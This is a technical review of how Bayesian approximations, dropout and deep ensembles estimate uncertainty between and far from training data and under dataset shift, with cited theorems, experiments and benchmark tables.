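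The same theorem applies to the difference between two logits, since each mask entry removes a unit's contribution to both logits at once. Suppose two clusters belong to the same class, and the logit difference has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 at their edges. The standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5 anywhere between them. If the mean also stays at 5, the closed formula that Kristiadi and colleagues used gives a confidence of at least 0.99 in the middle. If the standard deviation there were 5, the confidence would be 0.82.

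Even exact Bayesian linear regression has a convex variance, so a convex variance is not always a mistake. Foong and colleagues therefore checked what exact inference would give for the same ReLU network. With two clusters of data in a plane, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a Gaussian process equivalent to an infinitely wide Bayesian network gave almost identical results, and both were much less certain between the clusters. Mean-field inference and dropout were as confident there as at the data.

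The mean-field bound also weakens as the number of input dimensions grows. It extends from lines to a box centered on the origin, but the bound is then the sum of the variances at all the corners. A ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners, so the variance could rise substantially inside it without violating the theorem. In experiments with five-dimensional inputs, though, both methods were often more confident between clusters than at them, even on lines that the mean-field theorem does not cover.

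Dropping the inputs as well removes the convexity but brings other restrictions. With one hidden layer, the variance at the origin can't exceed the largest variance among any set of points surrounding it. If a network of any depth has a single input, dropout at rate r sometimes removes that input, and the network then gives the same output everywhere. Foong and colleagues deduced that if the standard deviation is below ε at two points, the average predictions there can differ by at most 2ε√(2/r). At r = 0.5 this is 4ε, so the network can't be confident at two points where its average predictions are very different.

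### What deeper networks can represent

A second hidden layer removes the restriction. Foong and colleagues proved that ReLU networks with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean function together with any continuous non-negative variance function, as closely as required, on a closed, bounded region. This holds for mean-field weights and for dropout at any rate strictly between 0 and 1, provided the inputs are not dropped.

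For dropout, the construction uses two second-layer units that output the same value v(x) and have output weights of +1 and −1. Together they contribute v(x) or −v(x) if the dropout mask keeps only one of them, and zero otherwise. Their contribution has mean zero and variance 2r(1 − r)·v(x)², which is half of v(x)² when the dropout rate r is 0.5. The first layer can give v(x) any shape, including a bulge in the gap. Other units supply the mean, and many copies of each first-layer unit average out the unwanted dropout noise.

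The theorem covers only a bounded region, so it does not affect the limits along a ray. It also proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

### What training finds

Foong and colleagues compared each approximation's uncertainty with that of the matching Gaussian process at 300 points on the line between their two clusters, for networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units. They divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by the approximation's, so a ratio of 1 is ideal and a higher ratio means overconfidence. Mean-field inference and dropout often had ratios of around 10 in the gap and somewhat below 1 at the data, and adding layers did not help. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which they ran only on the networks with one and two hidden layers, stayed close to 1. With a narrower prior, mean-field inference and dropout became less overconfident in the gap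 but more underconfident at the data.

To test whether optimization had simply missed better solutions, Foong and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers to copy the Gaussian process's mean and variance directly, including the bulge. They then shifted the training objective to the usual one in steps of 10% and trained for another 100,000 iterations. The bulge disappeared. Dropout networks with two hidden layers can therefore produce a bulge, unlike those with one, but the usual objective leads training away from the weights that do. Foong and colleagues concluded more cautiously that the objective is at least partly the cause.

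This matters in active learning. The naval dataset has 14 features, but most of its variation lies along one direction, so many examples lie roughly between others. Foong and colleagues started with five labelled examples and added the most uncertain one 50 times. The table gives the test error, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1:

| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, chosen / random | Mean-field, chosen / random | Dropout, chosen / random |
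|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.15 | 0.69 / 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 / 0.13 | 0.46 / 0.23 | 0.36 / 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 / 0.15 | 0.35 / 0.28 | 0.38 / 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 / 0.16 | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.45 / 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing examples by mean-field uncertainty was much worse than choosing at random, because it never selected any from the clusters nearest the center of the data. Dropout failed because it kept choosing examples from clusters it had already sampled heavily, where its uncertainty had not fallen. Osband's objection to dropout predicts this kind of behavior.

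### A defense of independent weights

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, accepted the theorems for one hidden layer but argued that assuming independent weights matters much less in deep networks, because multiplying several layers of independent weights gives a function with correlated coefficients. They proved that, under some smoothness conditions, a sufficiently wide network with two hidden layers and independent weights can approximate the whole predictive distribution at each input, not just its mean and variance.

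They also used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the posterior of networks with about 1,000 weights, then fitted Gaussians with and without correlations to one of its peaks. Ignoring the correlations made the approximation much worse in shallow networks but only slightly worse in deeper ones. On ImageNet, a large network reached 78.6% accuracy with or without correlations, but its calibration error, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy, was 0.046 without them and 0.020 with them.

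Foong and colleagues replied that these are different criteria. A match in weight space or a good ImageNet score provides little evidence about predictions in a gap, because ordinary test images come from the same distribution as the training images. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their proof doesn't show that variational inference will find the good approximation. That approximation may also require very wide networks, which can cause problems of their own. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) bounds how far the average prediction can move from the prior's value of zero.

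### Dropout tests in December 2025

More recent experiments are consistent with the earlier ones on dropout. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) sampled noisy points from a curve made of a sine wave and a random quadratic, with inputs from −1.3 to 1.3 but none between −0.5 and 0.5. Using 15, 50 and 150 training points, they compared a dropout network with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian tanh network sampled by a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The dropout network had two hidden ReLU layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15.

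The error bars of both Bayesian methods widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout error bars had almost the same width everywhere. More data made dropout's average prediction more accurate, even in the gap, but its error bars remained almost uniform in width. When Djupskås and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2, the dropout error bars widened by about the same amount everywhere. Four networks trained from different random starts made different average predictions, but their error bars were similarly uniform in width.

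A two-dimensional test gave the same result. The true surface had rapid ripples inside a circle, and all the training points lay outside the circle. The Gaussian process was uncertain inside the circle. Dropout had the same variance inside as outside, even though it made large errors inside.

Both dropout networks had two hidden layers, so the convexity theorem does not apply, and their error bars could in principle have grown in the gap if the layers were wide enough. Training therefore explains the flat error bars better than a limit of the method does. But the comparison is less controlled than that of Foong and colleagues, who matched the Gaussian process's prior to the network's. Djupskås and colleagues used a different kind of Gaussian process and tanh units in the Bayesian network, so some of the difference in shape may come from the models. They also kept the dropout rate fixed and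 called for further experiments before anyone rejects the method entirely.

Combining the dropout samples of networks trained from several random starts produced the missing bulge in uncertainty. Networks trained without dropout gave the shape closest to the Bayesian one. The combination is essentially a deep ensemble with added dropout noise, and most of its extra uncertainty in the gap comes from differences between the separately trained networks. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), a paper on fluid simulation, likewise notes that dropout samples tend to be correlated, which affects the diversity of the functions and the uncertainty estimates.

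### Deep ensembles in the gap

The convexity proof does not apply to separately trained networks, because training makes the weights within each network depend on one another. In the infinite-width theory of He and colleagues, the members' random differences are zero at the training inputs and can reappear between those inputs, much like the matched pairs above.

Experiments show that an ensemble's uncertainty does increase between clusters of training data. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, compared an ensemble of 50 networks with 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on regression data in several clusters. Between the clusters, the ensemble's uncertainty was similar to the sampler's, whereas mean-field inference was extremely overconfident. Adding networks to the ensemble brought its predictions closer to the sampler's,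 but drawing more samples from the mean-field approximation made almost no difference.

If the members' predictions at a point are roughly normal, the standard deviation estimated from the default five members has a typical error of about 35%, compared with 10% for fifty. A small ensemble can therefore have a narrow spread at some points in the gap by chance.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) compared ten methods with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* and found less consistent results. In one regression problem, the training set had 80 points on the two sides of the range and two in the middle.

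There, the ensemble was one of only two approximate methods that did not underestimate the uncertainty in the sparse region:

| | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test points inside the 95% intervals | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Average width of the intervals | 1.79 | 1.50 | 1.64 |
| Average prediction error | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.45 |

Dropout's intervals were wider on average than the ensemble's but contained far fewer of the test points, partly because its predictions were less accurate. Yao and colleagues ran another test in which the ensemble members learned very similar functions and the uncertainty estimates were poor. They concluded that ensembles are unreliable unless the training objective encourages diversity.

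Regularization can also remove the differences between ensemble members. According to *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021), when networks trained on resampled data are regularized, their predictions tend to converge where there are no data. Weight decay has a similar effect along directions absent from the training data.

Standard scores can hide such failures. Yao and colleagues ran a test with no training data between −1 and 1. One approximation had far too little uncertainty in this gap, yet its average log-likelihood was better than that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (−0.25 against −0.42). The approximation's average prediction happened to be right in the gap, so Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored worse because it was more uncertain there.

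For classifiers, a wider spread among ensemble members between clusters lowers confidence only if it brings some members' logit gaps close to or below zero. Suppose five members all have a logit gap of 5 at the edges of two clusters of the same class, which gives a confidence of 0.993. If their logit gaps in the middle are 9, 7, 4, 1 and −3, the averaged confidence falls to 0.75. If they are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the members also disagree more than at the edges, but the averaged confidence rises above 0.999. A bulge in uncertainty in a regression experiment therefore suggests, but does not guarantee, that a classifier will be less confident between clusters.

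## Measured confidence on scaled, noise and other distant inputs

In the most direct recent test, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout made predictions with almost complete confidence on inputs far outside their training data. Older tests on images gave more mixed results, partly because few used truly distant inputs.

### Points at a radius of up to 1,000

Grefsrud and colleagues published this test in August 2025, using synthetic data with two features and two classes. Both classes are spread evenly in all directions around the origin and differ only in how far from it their points tend to lie. Nearly all the training points lie within 50 of the origin. The researchers tested the trained networks at radii of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000, along five directions.

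The deep ensemble had 20 members, each with three hidden layers of 200 ReLU units. The dropout network had the same layers and a dropout rate of 0.3, and its prediction was an average over 200 masks. The uncertainty score was the standard deviation of the members' probabilities. At both distances, both methods gave one class a probability of about 1, with an uncertainty score of about 0. This held for training sets of 250 to 10,000 points, except that in one of the two datasets, the members of the ensemble trained on 5,000 points disagreed, and their uncertainty score varied widely between test points.

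An uncertainty near zero means that all the ensemble members, or all the dropout masks, gave the same class. If one of 20 fully confident members had predicted the other class, the standard deviation would have been 0.22. One such disagreement among 200 dropout masks would have raised dropout's uncertainty to 0.07. If the 20 members' predictions had been independent and random, they would have agreed in only about one direction in 500,000, so the training data must have determined them.

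The members agree because of how the data are laid out. The training points surround the origin, so the data vary in every direction, and one class is more common all the way around the outer edge. Every member therefore learns a logit gap that grows outwards in favor of that class, and extends it beyond the data. Weight decay cannot explain the agreement here, since under these training settings it would shrink an unused weight by less than 2%.

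The same study shows that other methods can detect that such points are unlike the training data. A Gaussian process trained on that data gave probabilities of about 0.5 and high uncertainty at both distances.

### When the extreme prediction is correct

Because Grefsrud and colleagues generated the data, they knew how often each class occurs at every radius. In the tail of the second dataset, the networks' extreme predictions matched these frequencies almost perfectly. In the first dataset, the networks ended up overestimating the class they favored.

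How badly they overestimated it depends on a likely misprint. The radii follow gamma distributions, each with a shape and a scale parameter, and the paper seems to print the two in the wrong order. With the printed values, no classifier could be more accurate than about 71% on the first dataset and 72% on the second, but the paper gives optimal accuracies of 73.8% and 73.9%. Exchanging shape and scale gives 74.0% and 73.5%, which fits much better. With the exchanged values, the class that dominates the edge of the training data has these true frequencies:

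| Radius | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 81% | 94% |
| 63 | 50% | 98.7% |
| 80 | 21% | 99.2% |
| 100 | 4% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 99.99% |

In the first dataset, the majority therefore switches to the other class at a radius of about 63. A training set of 10,000 points contains, on average, fewer than one point beyond that radius, so no method could have learned the switch from the data. The networks continued the trend at the edge of the training data, which is right in one dataset and wrong in the other.

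This weakens the case that the networks are overconfident if "overconfident" means that the stated probability is higher than the true frequency. By that standard, a confidence of nearly 100% at a radius of 1,000 is excellent in the second dataset, and the Gaussian process's 50% is poor. The networks are still overconfident if the word means that their confidence is higher than their training data justify. Neither training set had points at a radius of 1,000, yet the networks' uncertainty there was about zero in both cases, so a user could not have told which of the two predictions to trust.

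Grefsrud and colleagues point out that the two standards conflict. Suppose that someone has seen N examples, of which s belong to class 1, and estimates the probability of class 1 as

(s + a) / (N + 2a)

where a sets how strongly the estimate leans towards one half. With a = 0, the estimate is correct on average, but a single example of class 1 is enough to produce a probability of 1. With a = 1, the same example gives 2/3, and having no examples gives 1/2. An estimate that returns to one half where there are no data must therefore be slightly biased where there are few. The networks behaved much as if a were zero, although the paper warns against reading too much into this analogy.

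A further experiment avoids the conflict by giving both classes the same distribution, so the correct probability is 0.5 at every radius, whichever standard one applies. The ensemble and dropout both gave distant points probabilities that varied greatly with the direction and the training settings. Because there was no real difference between the classes, the networks must have extrapolated from chance patterns in the sample or from their random initialization.

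### Changing the networks

To check whether the result depended on the settings, Grefsrud and colleagues trained ensembles with 81 combinations of them, including one, three or eight hidden layers and different learning rates and strengths of weight decay. Some combinations produced less extreme predictions far from the data, but those networks also classified familiar points less accurately, often much less. Ensembles of five to 50 members gave similar results, as one would expect when the members all agree.

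Varying the dropout rate between 0.1 and 0.5 made little difference, except in the smallest networks. This also fits the theory if the units mostly pushed the output in the same direction.

They also tested Fellaji and colleagues' conflictual loss, which biases half the members towards each class. Far from the training data, these ensembles were as certain as ordinary ones. The loss adds the bias as extra labels on the training inputs, and the bias was weak in this experiment. For example, if a class has a true frequency of 81% at the edge of the data, a member biased against it should still learn a probability of around 70%. All the members then favor the same class at the edge, so there is little reason for their slopes beyond it to differ in sign.

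Replacing the ReLUs with tanh units stopped the logit gap from growing, and the probabilities settled at around 0.8 instead of 1. In the first dataset, predictions still varied too much with direction to be a reliable warning. In the second, the ensemble's uncertainty rose with distance when it had at least 1,000 training points, but dropout's did not. These results support the explanation that growing logits cause the extreme predictions of ReLU networks, but switching to tanh is not a dependable cure.

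These results all come from data with two features, and the paper includes a warning against generalizing beyond its datasets. With two features, the training data can easily cover every direction, but a set of photographs leaves many directions almost uncovered. In those directions, the ensemble members' random initializations have more influence on their predictions.

### Half-moons and hospital records

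An earlier two-dimensional test shows where ensemble members disagree. Ulmer and Cinà trained small ReLU networks on 500 points forming two interlocking half-moons, one for each class, and mapped several uncertainty scores over the surrounding plane. A single network was uncertain in a band along its decision boundary and certain in large areas on both sides. The ensemble's predictive entropy showed a more blurred band, which was wider still for an anchored ensemble, where each member is pulled towards different random weights.

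The vote-share limit predicts this pattern. Far from the data, each end of a member's boundary becomes a straight line that leaves the half-moons in a fixed direction. If the members' lines fan out over 10 degrees at each end, the members disagree on 20 of the 360 degrees, or about 6% of all directions, and vote unanimously on the rest. The uncertain wedges get wider with distance, but their share of directions stays the same.

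Mutual information showed a somewhat different pattern. It was lowest around the training data, as it should be, but for dropout the low values extended in a tube into areas with no data. The ordinary ensemble reduced this tube, and the anchored ensemble almost removed it. Class variance hardly changed across the plane except in the anchored ensemble.

These maps show the shape of the uncertain regions more reliably than the level of uncertainty. Ulmer and Cinà give the plotted range of mutual information as 4 to 5, but with two classes it cannot exceed 0.69 nats. They also don't report average confidence for distant points, so it can't be compared with the predicted vote shares.

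In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested a wide range of uncertainty methods on electronic health records, using patient groups that would be unfamiliar to the models in clinically meaningful ways. Almost none of the methods detected these patients convincingly, which partly contradicted earlier findings. Ulmer and Cinà describe the classifiers in that study as highly certain across vast areas far from the training data, and cite the study as a precedent for simulating shifts by multiplying inputs by a factor.

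Mistakes in hospital records can scale a feature in the same way. If someone enters a body weight in grams instead of kilograms, the value is a thousand times too large. If every member has learned that a complication becomes more likely as weight rises, all may predict it for this patient with near certainty.

### Noise images with ordinary pixel values

Most image tests stay within the normal range of pixel values. In an early example, the original deep ensembles paper, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on digits and tested them on letters, and trained others on house numbers and tested them on photographs. Predictive entropy on the unfamiliar images rose faster as they added ensemble members than as they added dropout masks, and dropout remained very confident about some of these images. These results show that averaging helps on unfamiliar pictures, but the letters are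 no farther from the origin than the digits, so they don't test how the methods behave on distant inputs.

Uniform noise, in which every pixel takes a random value within the valid range, looks more extreme. In the appendix to their follow-up paper on infinitely many ReLU features, Kristiadi and colleagues compared a single network with a deep ensemble on such images. The false-positive rate is the share of noise images that a confidence threshold would accept as familiar if it accepted 95% of the familiar images:

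| Training data | Confidence, one network | Confidence, ensemble | False positives, one network | False positives, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 64.7% | 73.9% | 26.2% | 86.0% |
| House numbers | 68.9% | 48.1% | 14.0% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 29.4% | 45.1% | 55.8% | 94.9% |

The ensemble was clearly better than the single network on noise only when the training images were house numbers. When trained on either set of photographs, it was more confident than the single network and accepted far more of the noise.

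Averaging cannot have caused that increase. An ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, so the members trained on CIFAR-10 must have averaged at least 73.9% confidence on noise. The single network, at 64.7%, was therefore less confident than the average member. Either confidence on noise differs a lot between training runs, or something else about the training differed. Such differences may also partly explain the lower confidence of the house-number ensemble, since the table does not report how much results vary across repeated ensembles.

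The same ensembles gave steadier results on real pictures. When trained on CIFAR-10, the ensemble was 3 to 9 percentage points less confident than the single network on all four sets of unfamiliar pictures, but both had an average false-positive rate of 47% on them. When trained on digits, the ensemble had an average false-positive rate of 10% on unfamiliar pictures, compared with 17% for the single network, although both had rates of nearly 100% on noise.

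Most pixels in an MNIST digit are black, so a uniform noise image, treated as a vector, is about 1.7 times as long as a typical digit. It is only about 1.1 times as long as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. For a digit network, even noise within the pixel range is therefore farther from the origin than typical training images, which is consistent with the small scaling factor that Hein and colleagues needed for digits.

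Even so, the result for digits is not universal. Meinke and Hein had earlier compared the same two methods, together with dropout, and found that noise was fairly easy to detect. The table gives their detection scores, where higher is better and 100 is the best possible:

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | One network | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, letters | 89.2 | 82.0 | 92.1 |
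| Digits, clothing | 97.4 | 93.1 | 99.2 |
| Digits, gray CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.7 | 94.7 | 100.0 |
| Digits, uniform noise | 95.2 | 87.9 | 97.9 |
| Digits, a second kind of noise | 100.0 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| Clothing, digits | 96.7 | 82.7 | 96.7 |

On uniform noise, the single network that Kristiadi and colleagues trained on digits had an AUROC of 0.001, meaning that it was more confident about almost every noise image than about the digits. Their ensemble's AUROC was 0.426, still below the 0.5 expected from chance. Since another group's digit networks separated the same kind of noise from digits quite well, results on unscaled noise evidently depend on details of the networks and their training. A good score on such noise is therefore weak evidence about other distant inputs.

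Dropout did worse than the single network in every row of this table, while the ensemble did at least as well. Meinke and Hein also judged methods by their worst case over a whole volume of inputs rather than at separate points. They report that only their own method passed this test. A method can therefore have a high average detection score and still give high confidence to inputs near the ones tested.

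These image results date from 2016 to 2021. Most come from small convolutional networks or from ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network used for the photographs and house numbers in the noise comparison. The results are useful for testing the theory, but their exact numbers may not be typical of current image models.

### Noise multiplied by 2,000

In their original paper on Gaussian weights, Kristiadi and colleagues tested inputs outside the pixel range. They multiplied 2,000 uniform noise images by 2,000 and measured the average confidence of a single network and of three Laplace approximations. One approximation puts a Gaussian distribution on the last layer's weights only. The other two cover the weights of all layers; one treats the weights as independent, and the other allows some correlations between them.

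| Training data | One network | Last layer | All layers, independent | All layers, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100.0% | 99.9% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 98.7% | 17.4% | 60.7% | 61.8% |
| House numbers | 98.7% | 27.5% | 60.8% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 99.5% | 5.9% | 41.5% | 37.1% |

The single-network column shows how much scaling the noise matters. In the follow-up paper, confidences on unscaled noise are 64.7% for CIFAR-10, 68.9% for house numbers and 29.4% for CIFAR-100. The two papers probably used the same three networks, because their confidences on unfamiliar photographs agree to a tenth of a percentage point. If so, multiplying the noise by 2,000 raised the CIFAR-100 network's confidence from 29.4% to 99.5%. A network can have suitably low confidence on noise in the pixel range and still reach almost full confidence farther out, as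 the single-network theorem predicts.

The last-layer method had the lowest confidence on three datasets but failed on the fourth, digits. Its AUROC there was 0.096, so it usually gave the scaled noise higher confidence than the digits. The correlated all-layer method reached 0.973 on the same task. The failure is compatible with the theory, whose confidence limit can be very close to 1 even with two classes.

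The failure does not occur on every digit task either. When Kristiadi and colleagues trained networks on only the two digits that are hardest to tell apart and scaled the noise by 100, the last-layer method's confidence was 67.5%, compared with 100% for the single network. On two-class versions of the other three datasets, its confidence was between 50.6% and 53.5%, close to the ideal of 50%. The method also lowered confidence on familiar images, for example from 96.3% to 76.4% on two CIFAR-10 classes.

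The comparison somewhat favors the Laplace methods, because Kristiadi and colleagues tuned them partly on unscaled noise of the same kind but did not tune the single network on it.

### Ten random votes

For more than two classes, these methods average the probabilities of networks with randomly sampled weights, so their confidence can be read as the share of sampled networks that predict the same class. The last-layer method used 100 samples. On scaled noise, its 99.9% confidence for digits means that practically all the samples predicted the same class. Its 17.4% confidence for CIFAR-10 is close to the value of about 15% expected for the most common class if each of 100 samples predicted one of the ten classes at random.

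A test in the follow-up paper matches the prediction even more closely. Kristiadi and colleagues again multiplied noise images by 2,000, but averaged only ten samples. They tested an all-layer Laplace approximation and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through late in a single training run. They then added their infinite-feature term, which should bring the confidence down to 10% with ten classes:

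| Method | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 64.5% | 63.4% |
| Laplace with infinite features | 29.9% | 27.5% |
| SWAG | 63.5% | 50.2% |
| SWAG with infinite features | 29.3% | 27.5% |

The confidence with infinite features is nearly three times the theorem's limit of 10% because that limit applies to an average over infinitely many samples, and only a small number were used. Far from the data, the extra term adds a large, independent random number to each logit, so each sample gives nearly all its probability to one random class. With ten samples and ten classes, the most common class accounts for 2.75 samples on average, for a confidence of 27.5%. Both methods had exactly this confidence on house numbers.

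If its members voted independently, a deep ensemble of ten would do no better than this on average. Neither table of scaled noise includes a deep ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout, so we can't tell from them whether the members of a real ensemble would disagree that much. SWAG is the nearest substitute. Its samples all come from one training run, and its confidence of 50% to 64% corresponds to five or six of ten votes for the leading class. If separate runs also disagree more than samples from one run on scaled noise, as Fort and colleagues found on house numbers, a deep ensemble would be less confident there than SWAG, and far less confident than the unanimous ensembles in the two-dimensional test.

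## Benchmarks of uncertainty under dataset shift

Under dataset shift, a model's inputs differ from its training data, for example because photographs are blurred or come from a new camera. When the shift is moderate, deep ensembles are usually much less overconfident than a single network, while Monte Carlo dropout helps less reliably. An ensemble can do well under such shifts and still make near-certain predictions on inputs far from the training data in a fixed direction, because ensembling helps only on inputs where the members predict different classes.

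### Three scores

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Negative log-likelihood is the average cross-entropy on the test data. The Brier score is the sum, over the classes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Lower is better for all three.

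If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first is correct, the negative log-likelihood is 0.36 and the Brier score is 0.14. Calibration error is calculated from many predictions. If a model is right on 60% of the inputs to which it gives 90% confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that group is 0.3.

A model can have zero calibration error and still be useless. If half of all emails are spam, predicting 50% for every email is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate spam from the rest. The other two scores penalize this because they are proper scoring rules.

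### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of uncertainty estimates under dataset shift. They trained networks on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, newsgroup messages, online advertisements and bacterial DNA, then tested them on shifted versions of the data. They corrupted the photographs in 16 ways, including noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. Their ensembles had ten members, and on the photographs they averaged dropout predictions over 128 masks.

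The table gives results over the 80 corrupted versions of each photograph dataset. The upper quartile is the calibration error that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| | One network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: median calibration error | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10: upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10: median Brier score | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
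| ImageNet: median calibration error | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet: upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| ImageNet: median Brier score | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.667 |

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption grew, though the ensemble got worse most slowly. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly corrupted images, but its calibration error rose quickly on badly corrupted ones, so a test on familiar data can mislead.

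Ovadia and colleagues ranked ensembles first on photographs. They also wrote that dropout was consistently better than temperature scaling, but their ImageNet results do not fully support this. Dropout had a lower calibration error than temperature scaling there, but its Brier score and negative log-likelihood were worse than those of a single uncorrected network.

Dropout on the last layer alone did little or nothing to improve calibration on CIFAR-10, where its median calibration error was 0.136. One would expect this if most units in that layer push the output in the same direction.

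The methods ranked differently on digits. Mean-field variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary digits but had the best Brier score on strongly rotated or shifted ones, because it was less confident. Ovadia and colleagues could not get variational inference to work well on ImageNet, and they warned that rankings on digits don't carry over to other data. When they showed the digit networks letters, most methods classified them as digits with high confidence.

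The ensemble again did best on text and DNA, but its results were not always good. The DNA networks learned to recognize ten classes of bacteria and were then tested on a mixture of those and 60 unfamiliar classes. Even the ensemble was correct on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

### Calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10

Kristiadi and colleagues included a similar test in their paper on infinitely many ReLU features. The values below are averages over all corruptions and severities, and the last-layer Gaussian method is their Laplace approximation without the infinite features:

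| | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.226 | 1.066 | 0.402 | 88.7% | 73.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.147 | 0.914 | 0.378 | 84.2% | 73.9% |
| Ensemble | 0.110 | 0.909 | 0.354 | 84.0% | 75.2% |
| Last-layer Gaussian | 0.080 | 0.872 | 0.363 | 80.0% | 73.9% |

The ensemble halved the calibration error, and the Gaussian method reduced it further with a single trained network. The ensemble was still the most accurate and had the best Brier score.

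The calibration errors in this paper are probably not comparable with those in other papers. Under the usual formula, the calibration error can't exceed the error rate plus the gap between average confidence and 100%. On clean digits, the single network had an accuracy of 99.4% and an average confidence of 99.2%, so its calibration error could be at most 1.4%, but the paper reports 5.4%. Giving every confidence group the same weight, however few predictions it contains, could produce an error that high.

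Subtracting accuracy from average confidence gives the same ranking, with gaps of 14.8 percentage points for the single network, 10.3 for temperature scaling, 8.8 for the ensemble and 6.1 for the Gaussian method.

Adding the infinite features barely changed these results. With one way of tuning them, the calibration error fell from 0.080 to 0.079. So a term that fully cures overconfidence in the limit can have almost no effect on the results of a benchmark of corrupted images.

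### New cameras, new regions and new writers

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, argued that artificial corruptions are too narrow a test. They used six datasets from WILDS, a collection of real shifts, including animal photographs from new camera locations, satellite images from later years, and product reviews by new writers. They also repeated the corrupted CIFAR-10 test and recorded whether each method was too confident or not confident enough. Accuracy and average confidence on CIFAR-10 were:

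| Corruption level | One network | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5%, 97.0% | 92.7%, 92.0% | 94.4%, 94.1% |
| 1 | 87.2%, 95.2% | 87.2%, 87.6% | 90.3%, 90.6% |
| 3 | 80.5%, 93.3% | 77.7%, 82.4% | 83.8%, 86.5% |
| 5 | 68.9%, 90.6% | 62.9%, 77.0% | 73.3%, 80.8% |

The single network lost 24 points of accuracy between clean images and the worst corruption (level 5), but only 6 points of confidence. Confidence fell further with dropout and the ensemble, but still less than accuracy did. Both methods were well calibrated on clean images and clearly overconfident at level 5.

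For most of the WILDS tasks, Seligmann and colleagues took networks already trained on other data and trained them further (fine-tuning). The next table again gives accuracy and average confidence. The satellite figures are for the region where each method did worst.

| | One network | Dropout | Ensemble | Ensemble of dropout networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, new cameras | 70.8%, 84.8% | 71.0%, 84.8% | 75.2%, 76.7% | 76.3%, 77.1% |
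| Satellite images | 31.0%, 83.6% | 30.7%, 82.7% | 34.2%, 61.3% | 35.3%, 60.6% |

The ensemble almost removed the overconfidence on animals. On satellite images, it reduced the gap from 53 points to 27, so a user who trusted its confidence would still be badly misled. Dropout changed almost nothing in either task. The animal networks used a dropout rate of 0.1, and at low rates the predictions made with different dropout masks differ little.

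The ensembles brought no benefit on two text tasks, classifying toxic comments and predicting review ratings with DistilBERT, a small language model. Seligmann and colleagues suspected that the members had reached the same solution because they started from the same pretrained weights. That can't be the whole explanation, since the members for the image tasks also shared their pretrained weights and differed at the start only in a new last layer. Training length was also similar, at about 84,000 updates for the toxic comments and 97,000 for the animal images. An ensemble built by fine-tuning one language model several times may therefore bring no benefit.

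Averaging can also make calibration worse. SWAG, a single-run method, was 4 points underconfident on clean CIFAR-10 images, and an ensemble of SWAG models was 10 points underconfident. Seligmann and colleagues concluded that ensembles are typically less confident but not automatically better calibrated.

A closer match to exact Bayesian inference did not guarantee better scores. At the worst corruption level, dropout's predictions were closer than the ensemble's to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow sampling method used as a reference. But the reference was only 59.2% accurate, and its negative log-likelihood was 1.23, worse than the ensemble's 0.94. This agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that accurate Bayesian inference can do badly on corrupted images.

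### Ensembles and one larger network

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters in a single network and a dropout network. The wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals under medium and strong corruption.

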